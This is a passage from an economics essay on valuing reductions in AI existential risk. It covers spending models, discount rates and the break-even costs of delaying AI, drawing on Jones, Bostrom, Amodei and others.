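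In the last column of the table, a cut of 1 in 1,000 at a pure rate of 0.1 percent would be worth $87 trillion, about three years of American output. No electorate would pay that. Shulman and Thornley warn against valuing a programme on longtermist assumptions and then comparing the result with the thresholds of ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a government that funded everything that passed such a test would lose its majority. The same objection applies to multiplying the VSL by a large M, because the VSL measures what citizens would pay for their own safety, and they may not be willing to pay the same price for the lives that M adds.

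They also argue that little would be lost by leaving the unborn out. The measures that do most to prevent extinction, such as AI safety research and pathogen surveillance, also save present lives cheaply enough to pass the ordinary test. Once a government has funded those, further measures are less effective, partly because safety measures overlap. In their illustration, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and better surveillance would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point.

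This is a claim about which projects exist. It would be wrong if some expensive measure, such as a long halt to AI development, reduced extinction risk far more than anything that passes the ordinary test.

For bunkers and similar projects that would save few present lives but might let humanity recover, Shulman and Thornley propose that the government ask how much citizens would pay out of moral concern. An average of $5 a year from each American would come to $1.65 billion a year. Citizens' concern for the future would then determine how much weight future generations get in the budget, so the government wouldn't need to choose a rate of pure time preference, δ.

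### How much Jones would spend

Jones also starts with people alive today, but he asks how much spending is best when each extra dollar reduces risk by less than the one before. To motivate the question, he says that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and that many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large.

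In the model, one representative person spends a share s of income on reducing AI risk during a ten-year period and consumes the rest. At the end of the period extinction either happens or doesn't. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, worth $7.5 million each by then. Without any spending, the risk is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of that, and a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part, so it cuts the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. Another year's GDP would halve what is left of the removable part, and so on. Spending a share s for ten years therefore leaves a risk of

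0.5% + 0.5% × 2^(−10s)

The best s is the one at which another dollar of consumption does as much good as another dollar of safety. With Jones's baseline numbers, his condition for this works out as

2^(10s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

The number 4.23 combines the first dollar's effect on the risk with the value of a life, which is 122 years of consumption after discounting. The left side grows with s because each further reduction in risk costs more. The factor (1 − s)² shrinks as s grows because people who have given up more consumption miss each further dollar more. The two sides are equal when s is 15.8 percent, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent.

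Jones changes one input at a time and finds that the best level of spending is 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 10.2 percent a year if the danger is twenty years away. He then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing the inputs at random 10 million times. The initial risk varies between 0 and 2 percent, the VSL between $5 million and $15 million, and the effectiveness of spending between zero and almost complete. The best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it.

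### Why tripling the stake doesn't triple the spending

Jones's "modest altruism" counts one extra generation, which triples the stake, much as a pure time preference rate of 1.1 percent would. But this raises optimal spending only from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP, which is less than double.

Most of this is because each year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable risk. If nothing else changed, tripling the value of survival would justify only 1.6 more halvings (2^1.6 is about 3), or 1.6 more years of GDP over the decade. That adds 16 percentage points to the yearly share, whatever the share was before. Baseline spending already removes two-thirds of the removable risk, and no amount of spending can reduce the other half of the total risk. Each dollar of consumption given up also matters more as spending rises. By Jones's measure of welfare, when people give up 15.8 percent of their income,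 a dollar of consumption does 1.4 times as much good as it does now, and when they give up 29.5 percent, it does twice as much.

Exactly tripling the stake in Jones's equation gives 27.4 percent. A stake 3.67 times as large gives his 29.5 percent, and that multiple results from discounting present lives to $7.5 million for the ten-year wait while leaving newborn lives at $20 million. An M of 3.67 corresponds to a pure rate of time preference of about 0.8 percent.

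In the simulations, the extra generation more than doubles average spending, from 8.1 to 18.4 percent, and cuts the share of runs with no spending from 33 to 15 percent. So the future matters most in the doubtful cases, where the value of present lives alone doesn't justify any spending.

### Does the baseline pass its own test?

American GDP is about $29 trillion, so $400 billion is 1.4 percent of a year's output. If spending a full year's output halves the removable risk, as Jones assumes, $400 billion cuts the probability of extinction by about 1 in 21,000. Counting only present people, it would have to cut the probability by 1 in 8,500 to break even. The reduction is too small by a factor of about 2.5, yet optimal spending in Jones's model is more than ten times $400 billion every year for a decade.

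I can't see a way to reconcile the two.

The most likely explanation is a mismatch of units in the condition for s. Its left side and the 4.23 reflect the effect of ten years of spending on the risk, but the sacrifice weighed against that effect is only one year's consumption. Jones's own figures also show the mismatch. He estimates that people would pay at most 60 percent of one year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk, but spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years would total 158 percent of one year's GDP.

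Counting all ten years of sacrifice divides the 4.23 by ten. The right side of the condition then starts at 0.42, below the 1 on the left, so the best spending for present people is zero. The table multiplies the stake by M and solves the condition both ways.

| Who counts | M | Best yearly spending, Jones's condition | Best yearly spending, ten years of sacrifice counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 1 | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
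| Everyone, δ = 3% | 1.6 | 20.9% | 0 |
| Everyone, δ = 1% | 3.2 | 28.1% | 3.4% |
| Everyone, δ = 0.1% | 25.7 | 48.5% | 25.8% |

With the correction, the pure rate decides whether Jones's baseline justifies any spending. Spending is justified only if the stake is at least about 2.4 times that of present people, which requires a pure rate below about 1.5 percent, or 2.2 percent after allowing for the ten-year wait. If the risk is greater, the stake of present people is enough. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median risk is 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the corrected condition gives spending of 8.3 percent of GDP for present people alone. The simulations presumably have the same problem, so their averages are probably too high as well.

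Jones's main claims have hardly changed since the first drafts. Jones repeated the simulation averages in slides from August 2025 and added that spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP, is easy to justify. The paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), then became a chapter of a book on the economics of transformative AI. Its abstract still says that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even with no weight on future generations, though it now places the risk in the next decade or two. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports the same average of about 8 percent and the same third of runs at zero.

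Growiec and Prettner reach a similarly large figure with a different approach. Even at the lowest expert risk estimates, their planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption a year to avoid the risk. But the planner pays this every year forever, and the model assumes that AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, which makes survival worth far more than in Jones's baseline.

### What the critics object to

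In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly against AI risk but doubts that the VSL shows how much people will pay to prevent extinction. She compares the VSL with US spending on asteroid defence, assuming that about $3 billion has halved the yearly risk of an asteroid destroying the country, from 2.4 in a million. Over ten years, this saves about 4,000 American lives on average. The cost is roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

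With that value, the $400 billion programme must cut the risk by 1 in 640 to break even if only present people count. Including future generations, at a pure time preference rate of 0.1 percent, lowers the required cut to 1 in 16,000. Chevalier's figure is rough because it treats a strike by a city-killing asteroid on American soil as the death of the whole population. Excluding those strikes, the implied value is about $1.2 million, still far below the official one.

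People may care about preventing extinction even when spending on it is low. In a survey Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests the public may be bad at judging very small probabilities. Countries also have a reason to spend less, because a nation that prevents extinction protects everyone else for free. A poorer country might speed up its AI development while richer ones pay for safety.

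In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2023), Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questions the same step from individual deaths to extinction. The date on the slides must be a slip, since Jones's paper is from 2025. Lashkari also doubts the surveys behind the risk estimates, because people handle small probabilities badly and their answers depend on how a question is framed. He raises the possibility that a government dislikes not knowing the odds and so plans for the worst plausible ones. That would favour more spending if the size of the danger is uncertain, but less if it is unclear whether the spending works.

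A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* objects that some global health charities save a life for about $5,000, or 1/2,000 of Jones's VSL. If the $400 billion programme cuts the risk by the break-even 1 in 8,500, it saves 40,000 American lives on average, or about 940,000 lives if it protects the whole world. At $5,000 each, the same money would save 80 million. Charities could not absorb $400 billion at that price, but the comparison shows that breaking even against ordinary consumption is a low bar.

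Lashkari's most practical doubt is about Jones's treatment of safety as something people can buy separately from AI, since most of the safety proposals Lashkari looks at would also affect how AI is developed. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *i think we will be ok*, arguing that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right about the method, the cost of safety is mostly the benefits of AI that people go without during the slowdown.

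## Costs that last and costs of delay

A $400 billion programme is a one-time cost. A permanent restriction on AI would cost something every year, and the slowdown Gans describes would delay any benefits from AI. The pure rate, δ, affects the break-even cut in risk differently in each case.

A one-off cost is easiest to compare with the others if it is stated in welfare. Suppose a programme costs 1 percent of one year's world welfare. At a pure time preference rate of δ, an endless steady future is worth 1/δ years of world welfare, so the programme breaks even if it cuts the extinction risk by 0.01 × δ. That is 0.001 percentage points at a rate of 0.1 percent, 0.01 points at 1 percent and 0.03 points at 3 percent.

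### Paying for ever

A policy could reduce welfare by a share s every year for as long as humanity lasts. For such a policy, p is the probability of extinction without it and p* is the break-even cut.

1. Without the policy, the future is worth (1 − p)/δ world-years on average.
2. With the policy, humanity survives with probability 1 − p + p*, and each year is worth only 1 − s. The future is worth (1 − p + p*)(1 − s)/δ.
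3. Setting the two equal, δ cancels and leaves p* = (1 − p) × s/(1 − s).

When p and s are small, p* is about s. A policy that permanently lowers welfare by 1 percent has to cut the risk by about 1 percentage point to break even, whether δ is 0.1 percent or 3 percent. Counting unborn people makes no difference either, because someone who cares only about present people would replace 1/δ with G in both steps, and G would cancel too.

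If a year of life is worth about 6 times yearly consumption, as in the surveys mentioned earlier, giving up 1 percent of consumption lowers welfare by only about a sixth of 1 percent. A permanent 1 percent consumption tax to pay for AI safety would therefore break even if it cut AI risk by about 0.17 percentage points, or 1 in 600.

Costs that last for a limited time fall between one-time and permanent costs. Giving up a share s of welfare for T years breaks even if it cuts risk by about s × (1 − e^(−δT)), where δ is the rate of pure time preference. For 1 percent of welfare over ten years, the required cut is 0.01 percentage points at a rate of 0.1 percent, 0.1 points at 1 percent and 0.26 points at 3 percent. The rate matters less the longer the cost lasts.

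### Waiting for AI

Suppose that deploying AI either ends humanity immediately, with probability p, or permanently raises yearly welfare from w₀ to w₁. A government can deploy it now, or wait D years and use the time to cut the risk by p*.

1. Deploying now is worth (1 − p) × w₁/δ.
2. Waiting first gives D years at the old level, worth w₀ × (1 − e^(−δD))/δ. After that, AI succeeds with probability 1 − p + p*, which is worth e^(−δD) × (1 − p + p*) × w₁/δ today.
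3. Set the two equal, cancel the 1/δ, divide by w₁ and multiply by e^(δD). This gives

p* = (e^(δD) − 1) × (1 − p − w₀/w₁)

The first factor is the share of the better future's value lost by delaying it D years, which is roughly δD. The second is the average improvement over the present from deploying now, as a share of w₁. If AI would make life enormously better and the risk is small, the second factor is close to 1, and a one-year delay breaks even at about δ. If AI would only double welfare, the second factor is about a half.

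| Break-even cut, in percentage points (small p) | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year, w₁ far above w₀ | 0.10 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 years, w₁ far above w₀ | 0.20 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| 10 years, w₁ far above w₀ | 1.0 | 10.5 | 35 |
| 1 year, w₁ = 2w₀ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 2 years, w₁ = 2w₀ | 0.10 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 10 years, w₁ = 2w₀ | 0.50 | 5.3 | 17.5 |

A delay can't remove more risk than there is, so setting p* equal to p shows that waiting can be worthwhile only if the initial risk is at least (1 − e^(−δD)) × (1 − w₀/w₁). With δ at 3 percent, the minimum for a ten-year delay is 26 percent if w₀ is negligible relative to w₁, or 13 percent if AI would double welfare. At that minimum, the delay has to remove all of the risk to break even.

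If AI only makes people richer, w₁ may not rise very far above w₀. In the welfare functions that *The AI Dilemma* uses, a year of life today is worth 6 times yearly consumption, and if η is 2, no amount of wealth can raise its value above 7 on the same scale. Then w₀/w₁ is at least 6/7, and a one-year delay at a 1 percent rate breaks even at no more than 0.14 points. With η = 1 there is no ceiling, but doubling welfare requires consumption about 400 times today's. So the upper rows of the table apply to a world in which AI also makes people much healthier, much longer-lived or much more numerous.

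### An extra year or two

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

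The essay doesn't put a number on "greatly". Growiec and Prettner list Amodei's own estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe as 10 to 25 percent. If the risk is 10 percent and the slowdown halves it, the cut is 5 points. At that level of risk, even with w₁ far above w₀, a one-year delay needs a cut of at most 2.7 points to break even. A two-year delay needs 0.2 points at a rate of 0.1 percent, 1.8 at 1 percent and 5.6 at 3 percent. A 5-point cut is therefore enough in every case except the two-year delay at 3 percent, and it is enough there too if AI would only double welfare.

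The case for delay is weaker if the risk is low. Halving a 2 percent risk removes 1 percentage point. That easily justifies a two-year delay at a pure time preference rate of 0.1 percent and just about justifies a one-year delay at 1 percent, but at 3 percent it doesn't justify even one year.

These figures probably overstate the cost of what Amodei wants. He says that pacing doesn't mean halting training and that progress would still seem fast, so people would keep getting some of the benefits during the slowdown. In a follow-up that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposed laws that include speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

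Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown of a year or two is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that getting the risk very low would take many years, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If the delay lasts ten years, the initial risk is 10 percent and w₁ is far above w₀, the delay must cut the risk by 0.9 percentage points to break even at a rate of 0.1 percent. At 1 percent it must cut the risk by 9.5 points, nearly all of it, and at 3 percent no cut is large enough.

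A higher estimate of the risk strengthens his case in two ways, because there is more risk to remove and less to lose by waiting. At an initial risk of 50 percent and a 1 percent rate, the ten-year delay must cut the risk by 5.3 percentage points to break even. If AI would only double welfare, the second factor is zero at this risk, so the delay loses nothing.

### Delay when every year counts

With δ = 0, the first factor in the formula is zero, so any delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), long before the debate over slowing AI. The paper begins with what seems to be a case for speed. An advanced civilisation could fill our galactic supercluster with people, so every second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, on his most conservative estimate.

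Bostrom then explains why a utilitarian should care about safety anyway. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could cause would last years or decades, a tiny fraction of the total. Extinction would lose all of that time. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. That figure implies a future of at least roughly a billion years, since 10 million years is 1 percent of a billion.

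Discounting greatly shortens the delay that a 1-point cut in risk can justify. With w₁ far above w₀, that delay is ln(1.01)/δ, which is ten years at a rate of 0.1 percent, one year at 1 percent and four months at 3 percent. Bostrom says that his conclusion could accommodate some discounting, but the figure of 10 million years requires a rate of about a ten-millionth of 1 percent a year. The more modest claim that a point of safety is worth a delay of several years holds at 0.1 percent, but not at 1 percent.

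### How much risk is growth worth?

Giving up AI altogether amounts to delaying it forever. As the delay D grows, the smallest risk that justifies the delay approaches 1 − w₀/w₁, and δ drops out, as it did for permanent costs. So if AI doubles welfare immediately, giving it up makes sense only if the risk is above 50 percent, however patient the planner is. Jones studied a version of this choice in a 2024 paper, which Houlden's post *The AI Dilemma* summarises and extends.

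In Jones's simplest model, society runs AI for T years and then switches it off. Each year of running adds g to growth and carries an extinction risk of m. The model puts all the growth and risk at the start, after which society, if it survives, consumes at its final level for ever. The rate of pure time preference, δ, therefore only scales welfare by 1/δ and doesn't affect the best T. Society should run the AI until a year of life is worth g/m times yearly consumption.

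With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the ratio of growth to risk (g/m) is 10. Welfare reaches 10 after 40 years if η = 1, at a total risk of 33 percent, and after 4.5 years if η = 2, at a total risk of 4.4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/m is only 5. Welfare is already 6 today, so the AI should never run.

Houlden also describes a richer model in which growth takes time and society either deploys AI permanently or never does. Here the tolerable risk does depend on the discount rate. A simple case shows why. Let η be 2, let incomes grow by 2 percent a year without AI, and let AI make everyone unimaginably rich at once:

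1. With AI, welfare is 7 every year, worth 7/δ in total.
2. Without it, welfare is 7 − e^(−0.02t) in year t, worth 7/δ − 1/(δ + 0.02).
3. The tolerable risk is the share of the total that AI adds, δ/(7 × (δ + 0.02)).

The break-even risk is 0.7 percent at a pure time preference rate of 0.1 percent, 4.8 percent at 1 percent and 8.6 percent at 3 percent. People would get close to the ceiling of 7 even without AI, so AI only gets them there sooner, and a patient planner won't risk much for that.

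Longer lives are different because they benefit every generation. If AI halves a yearly death rate of 1 percent and people discount their own future at 1 percent, each life is worth a third more. That gain alone would justify a risk of 25 percent, whatever the rate at which the government discounts later generations.

### How long to pause

In Houlden's extension, society can pause before it deploys AI. A six-month pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, and deployed AI brings growth of 30 percent. The pause raises welfare only when η is fairly low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. In the best case, the pause adds 3.27 percent to the discounted value of the future. Where it lowers welfare, the loss is around 0.4 percent.

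Houlden then lets the planner choose how long to pause, assuming each year of pause cuts the yearly risk by 10 or 20 percent. At 10 percent, a five-year pause lowers the risk from 1 to 0.6 percent a year, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent. In the post's original results, a pause is worthwhile only if risk falls quickly and either η or the discount rate is low. In August 2025, however, Houlden reported that the code had found local optima instead of the best overall choice, and that pausing is the best choice in some further cases under the corrected code.

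The delay formula gives a simpler rule, which is that waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it removes more than δ × (1 − p − w₀/w₁) of risk. If deployment carries a one-off risk of 10 percent that falls by a tenth of its current value each year, and w₁ is far above w₀, the best delay is 22 years when δ is 0.1 percent, about one year when it is 1 percent, and zero when it is 3 percent.

### Growiec and Prettner's planner

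Growiec and Prettner compare a world that grows at 1.75 percent a year without AI with one that grows at 30 percent after AI takes over decision-making, but that may end in extinction at the moment of takeover. In their baseline η is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3 percent. Their planner would accept AI only if the extinction risk is below 0.28 percent. (One passage of the paper prints 0.0028 percent, which is a slip for the fraction 0.0028.)

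The table gives their results for 30 percent growth. The third row applies their formula with a different value of life.

| | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable risk, η = 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| Tolerable risk, η = 1.5 (baseline) | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| The same, if a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption | 4.3% | 12% | 16% | 16% |
| Tolerable risk, η = 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |
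| Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction, η = 1.5 | 3,567 years | 613 years | 196 years | 118 years |
| Yearly payment to remove an immediate 10% risk, η = 1 | nearly 100% | 98% | 87% | 81% |

The paper says that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk. That is true when η is 1, because the gains from growth never stop accumulating. But in the baseline, the planner who discounts at 0.2 percent tolerates less than a third of the risk that the planner who discounts at 3 percent does. Welfare has a ceiling when η is above 1, so AI again only brings people close to that ceiling sooner.

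The 0.28 percent also depends on an extremely high value of life. The model sets welfare to zero at subsistence and reproduces the published figures only if people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum. A year of life is then worth roughly 430 times a year's consumption, compared with about 6 in surveys. With the survey value, the tolerable risk at 3 percent is 16 percent, almost sixty times as high. The baseline is therefore poor evidence that society should reject all but the tiniest risks, though it shows how strongly the answer depends on η.

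The planner's willingness to pay holds up better. With η = 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year forever to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Using the survey value of life lowers this only to 80 percent. For a 1 percent risk at takeover and another 1 percent fifty years later, the payment at 30 percent growth is 96 percent of consumption at the lowest rate, 52 percent at 1 percent, 25 percent at 3 percent and 18 percent at 5 percent. The paper's figure of "at least 10 percent" is the lower bound across all the rates and growth rates tested.

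This is consistent with the result that δ doesn't matter for permanent costs, because the planner gives up 10 percent of welfare to remove a 10 percent risk whatever δ is. The equivalent loss of consumption varies with δ because, with η = 1, losing half of one's income reduces welfare by the same amount at any income. As people become very rich, that amount becomes a small part of their welfare, and a patient planner gives those years more weight.

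### People who die while the world waits

The delay formula adds up welfare year by year, regardless of who receives it. If an old person dies during the delay and a child is born, the total stays the same, even though the old person might have lived to be cured without the delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the question only for people alive today. He notes that 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If people now have 40 years left on average, deploying it immediately would lengthen the average life unless the risk that it would kill everyone exceeded 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. This is the earlier formula, 1 − w₀/w₁, with years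 of life in place of welfare.

Discounting lowers the threshold because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. If the yearly risk of death is constant, as in Bostrom's model, and pure time preference applies within each life, the threshold falls to 93 percent at a rate of pure time preference of 0.1 percent a year, 69 percent at 1 percent and 44 percent at 3 percent.

For a short delay, the same algebra gives a break-even cut per year of about

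(1 − p)(δ + m₀) − (q₀/q₁)(δ + m₁)

where m₀ and m₁ are yearly death rates before and after AI, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If quality stays the same and p is small, δ cancels and the cut is simply m₀ − m₁, the share of people whom earlier deployment would have saved. Otherwise the sign of the effect depends on how much better life becomes. A higher δ favours waiting when q₀/q₁ is above 1 − p and favours speed when it is below. Bostrom's own results show the same reversal: discounting postpones the best launch date if AI only lengthens life, and brings it forward if life afterwards is much better.

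His model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes a constant death rate and 40 years of remaining life, which implies that 2.5 percent of people die each year. The actual figure is about 62 million deaths a year (170,000 a day), or 0.8 percent of the people now alive. At that rate, a one-year delay that doesn't affect quality of life breaks even for existing people if it cuts risk by about 0.7 points, instead of 2.4. If AI would also make life vastly better, the break-even cut is δ + m₀, or about 0.9 points when δ is 0.1 percent, 1.8 when it is 1 percent and 3.8 when it is 3 percent. Ignoring the unborn makes this cut nine times as large as it would be if everyone counted at the lowest δ, but only about a quarter larger at the highest.

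In a foreword to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he left out the perspective of future generations because of length, and that other factors would also affect the best date. Haggstrom still objects to the approach. In *Full speed ahead*, he counts the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Delay that buys no safety

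Every break-even figure above measures the loss from a delay. Whether a real slowdown justifies that loss depends on what developers do with the time. If they do nothing useful, the loss is the same as if extinction risk had risen by p*. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

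Bostrom reaches a similar view about when to delay. He assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. Progress would come in a burst in the first weeks or months, stay fast for perhaps another year and then slow down a lot. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then hold it back for some months or a few years. In some, it is also better to speed up development to reach the productive period sooner. A slowdown before the system is finished, like Amodei's, would depend on today's models being informative enough for safety research.

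A pause can also increase the risk. Bostrom warns that AI just short of superintelligence might make the world more dangerous, for example by making biological weapons easier to build, in which case a long wait at that stage would lead to more deaths. Lifland expects a very safe outcome to need a much longer slowdown than America's lead over China allows, so the United States probably can't slow down for long enough alone. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that selfish actors who value their own survival will accept bigger gambles than humanity should, and that better techniques from safety research may encourage them to deploy AI they would otherwise have thought too dangerous.

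## How growth, other extinction risks and population change alter the multiplier

A steady future is worth 1/δ world-years because each year brings the same welfare, discounted at the pure rate δ. In reality, people may get richer, another disaster may end humanity anyway, and the population may grow or shrink. These changes can alter the value of the future by a factor of several when δ is 0.1 percent, but they barely affect it when δ is 3 percent.

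### Income growth

Clancy accounts for income growth when he values the long-run future. He counts a healthy year at today's income as 2 units of welfare and adds the natural logarithm of the ratio of future income to today's. At ten times today's income, a healthy year is worth 2 + ln(10) ≈ 4.3 units, about 2.2 times as much as one now.

If incomes grow by 1 percent a year, the logarithm of income rises by about 0.01 a year, so each person gets 2 + 0.01t units of welfare in year t. Each person gets 2 units today, so the world's welfare in year t is 1 + 0.005t world-years if the population stays constant.

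Write x for the yearly rate, so that each year's weight is 1 − x times the last one. Write G for Clancy's growth term, 0.01. (This G is not the present generation's stake.) The sum then goes as follows:

1. The total is the sum of (1 − x)^t × (1 + tG/2) over all years from t = 0.
2. The 1s add up to 1/x, as in the steady case.
3. Each year's growth raises welfare by G/2 in that year and in every later year. A permanent gain of G/2 is worth (G/2)/x when it starts.
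4. Such gains start in year 1, year 2 and so on. The weights of those starting years add up to (1 − x)/x, so growth adds (G/2)(1 − x)/x² in all.
5. The total is 1/x + (G/2)(1 − x)/x².

This gives about 5,995 world-years at 0.1 percent, 150 at 1 percent and 39 at 3 percent. With growth, the future is worth about 155 times as much at the lowest rate as at the highest, compared with 30 times without growth. The growth term has x² in the denominator, so dividing the rate by ten multiplies that term by about a hundred.

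Present people gain from growth too, but only for the rest of their lives. At a pure time preference rate of 0.1 percent, their stake rises from 39.0 to 44.1 world-years, while the value of the whole future rises sixfold, so the multiplier rises from 25.7 to 136. At 1 percent the multiplier rises from 3.2 to 4.3, and at 3 percent from 1.6 to 1.7.

The figure of 5,995 is hard to take literally because half of it comes from after year 1,500 of the calculation, when incomes would be more than three million times today's. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes the same complaint about endless growth. Income per person of $12,000, growing by 2.1 percent a year, would pass 10^100 dollars within 11,000 years.

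The result also depends on how much a year of life is worth today. Clancy values a healthy year at 2 units, or two years' income. With the survey value of 6 instead, the same growth adds a third as much, and the future at a rate of 0.1 percent is worth about 2,700 world-years.

Logarithmic welfare keeps rising for ever. If welfare levels off as people grow rich, growth matters far less. With η = 2, welfare can only rise from 6 today to the ceiling of 7, so even unlimited wealth adds just a sixth. Being ten times richer raises it by 15 percent, where Clancy's function gives 115 percent. For incomes that grow at a rate g, the value of the future is

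(7/δ − 1/(δ + g))/6

At 1 percent growth, that comes to 1,152 world-years with a pure time preference of 0.1 percent, 108 with 1 percent and 34.7 with 3 percent. The corresponding multipliers are 28.5, 3.4 and 1.6, close to those of the steady future. Most of the value that Clancy's growth term adds therefore comes from an assumption about people thousands or millions of times richer than anyone alive. Nobody has evidence about the well-being of such people.

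### The rates behind Clancy's break-even values

Clancy works backward from each of his break-even values, at which an extra year of science does as much harm as good, to find the matching discount rate. He takes the extinction risks behind those values from a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and domain experts debated long-run dangers.

If λ is the break-even value in world-years, setting the total equal to λ and multiplying by x² gives a quadratic equation:

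λx² − (1 − G/2)x − G/2 = 0

The last column of the table shows the solution. Clancy gives the rates only for the model with realistic health, in which medical progress slows over time. In the simplified model, health gains from science never slow, so science does more good and can justify more risk.

| Whose forecast | Extinction risk per year | Health model | Break-even value, world-years | Matching rate |
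|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 1 in 4,375 | Realistic | 95 | 1.4% |
| Domain experts | 1 in 4,375 | Simplified | 472 | 0.45% |
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | Realistic | 18,967 | 0.05% |
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | Simplified | 90,964 | 0.02% |

The extra year of science does net harm at any discount rate low enough to make the future worth more than the break-even value. Clancy compares his results with a 0.2 percent rate from earlier work on the benefits of research and with the 1.1 percent that US guidance from 2023 recommends for the longest-run effects. His formula makes the future worth about 1,750 world-years at 0.2 percent and 132 at 1.1 percent. Under realistic health assumptions, both figures are above the experts' break-even value and far below the superforecasters', so at either rate faster science does net harm on the experts' forecasts and net good on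 the superforecasters'.

The thresholds apply only to a year of science and to engineered pandemics, so they cannot be used to estimate the value of reducing AI risk. The formula for the value of the future still applies, because extinction destroys the same future whatever causes it.

The May 2024 version of Clancy's report mistakenly prints a factor of 0.99526 beside the 1.4 percent rate. That factor belongs to a rate of 0.47 percent, at which the future is worth 432 world-years. An earlier version gave 432 as the experts' break-even value, so Clancy probably updated the value and the percentage but forgot to update the factor.

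### Other extinction risks

Preventing an AI catastrophe doesn't guarantee an endless future, since a pandemic or a nuclear war could still end humanity later. Let h be the hazard rate, the yearly probability that humanity ends from causes the programme doesn't touch. Humanity is then still there after t years with probability e^(−ht), and the expected welfare in year t has the weight

e^(−δt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(δ + h)t)

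The hazard rate h adds to the pure rate δ, so a steady future is worth 1/(δ + h). With h at 0.2 percent, the value of the future falls from 1,000 world-years to 333 at a pure rate of 0.1 percent, from 100 to 83 at 1 percent, and from 33 to 31 at 3 percent. The multiplier falls from 25.7 to 9.0 at the lowest rate, from 3.2 to 2.8 at the middle rate, and hardly at all at the highest, because discounting by 3 percent a year already gives little weight to a disaster three hundred years away.

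A hazard of 0.2 percent a year means an 18 percent chance of extinction per century, which is high but has defenders. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, or about 0.18 percent a year spread over a century. His total includes 10 percent for AI, but h should exclude whatever risk a programme removes. Without AI, the risk is about 7 percent a century, or 0.08 percent a year, which makes the future worth 565 world-years at a pure rate of 0.1 percent. Any AI risk that the programme leaves in place, in this century or later, still belongs in h. Natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes hardly matter, because Ord puts them at one in ten thousand for the century.

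Stern's pure time preference rate of 0.1 percent a year is already an allowance for extinction risk, so an analyst who adopts it and adds a full hazard rate counts some of that risk twice.

### Thorstad's Simple Model

Thorstad, developing a model of Ord's, asks what the hazard does to the value of reducing risk when there is no pure time preference at all. His Simple Model has three assumptions. Every century of human life has the same value v, every century carries the same extinction risk r, and extinction ends all value. The expected value of the future is then the sum of v(1 − r)^i over all centuries from i = 1, or

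v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth four centuries of human life if the extinction risk is 20 percent a century, and nearly a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. Its value comes out in three steps:

1. The action raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r.
2. Surviving this century is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which adds up to v/r.
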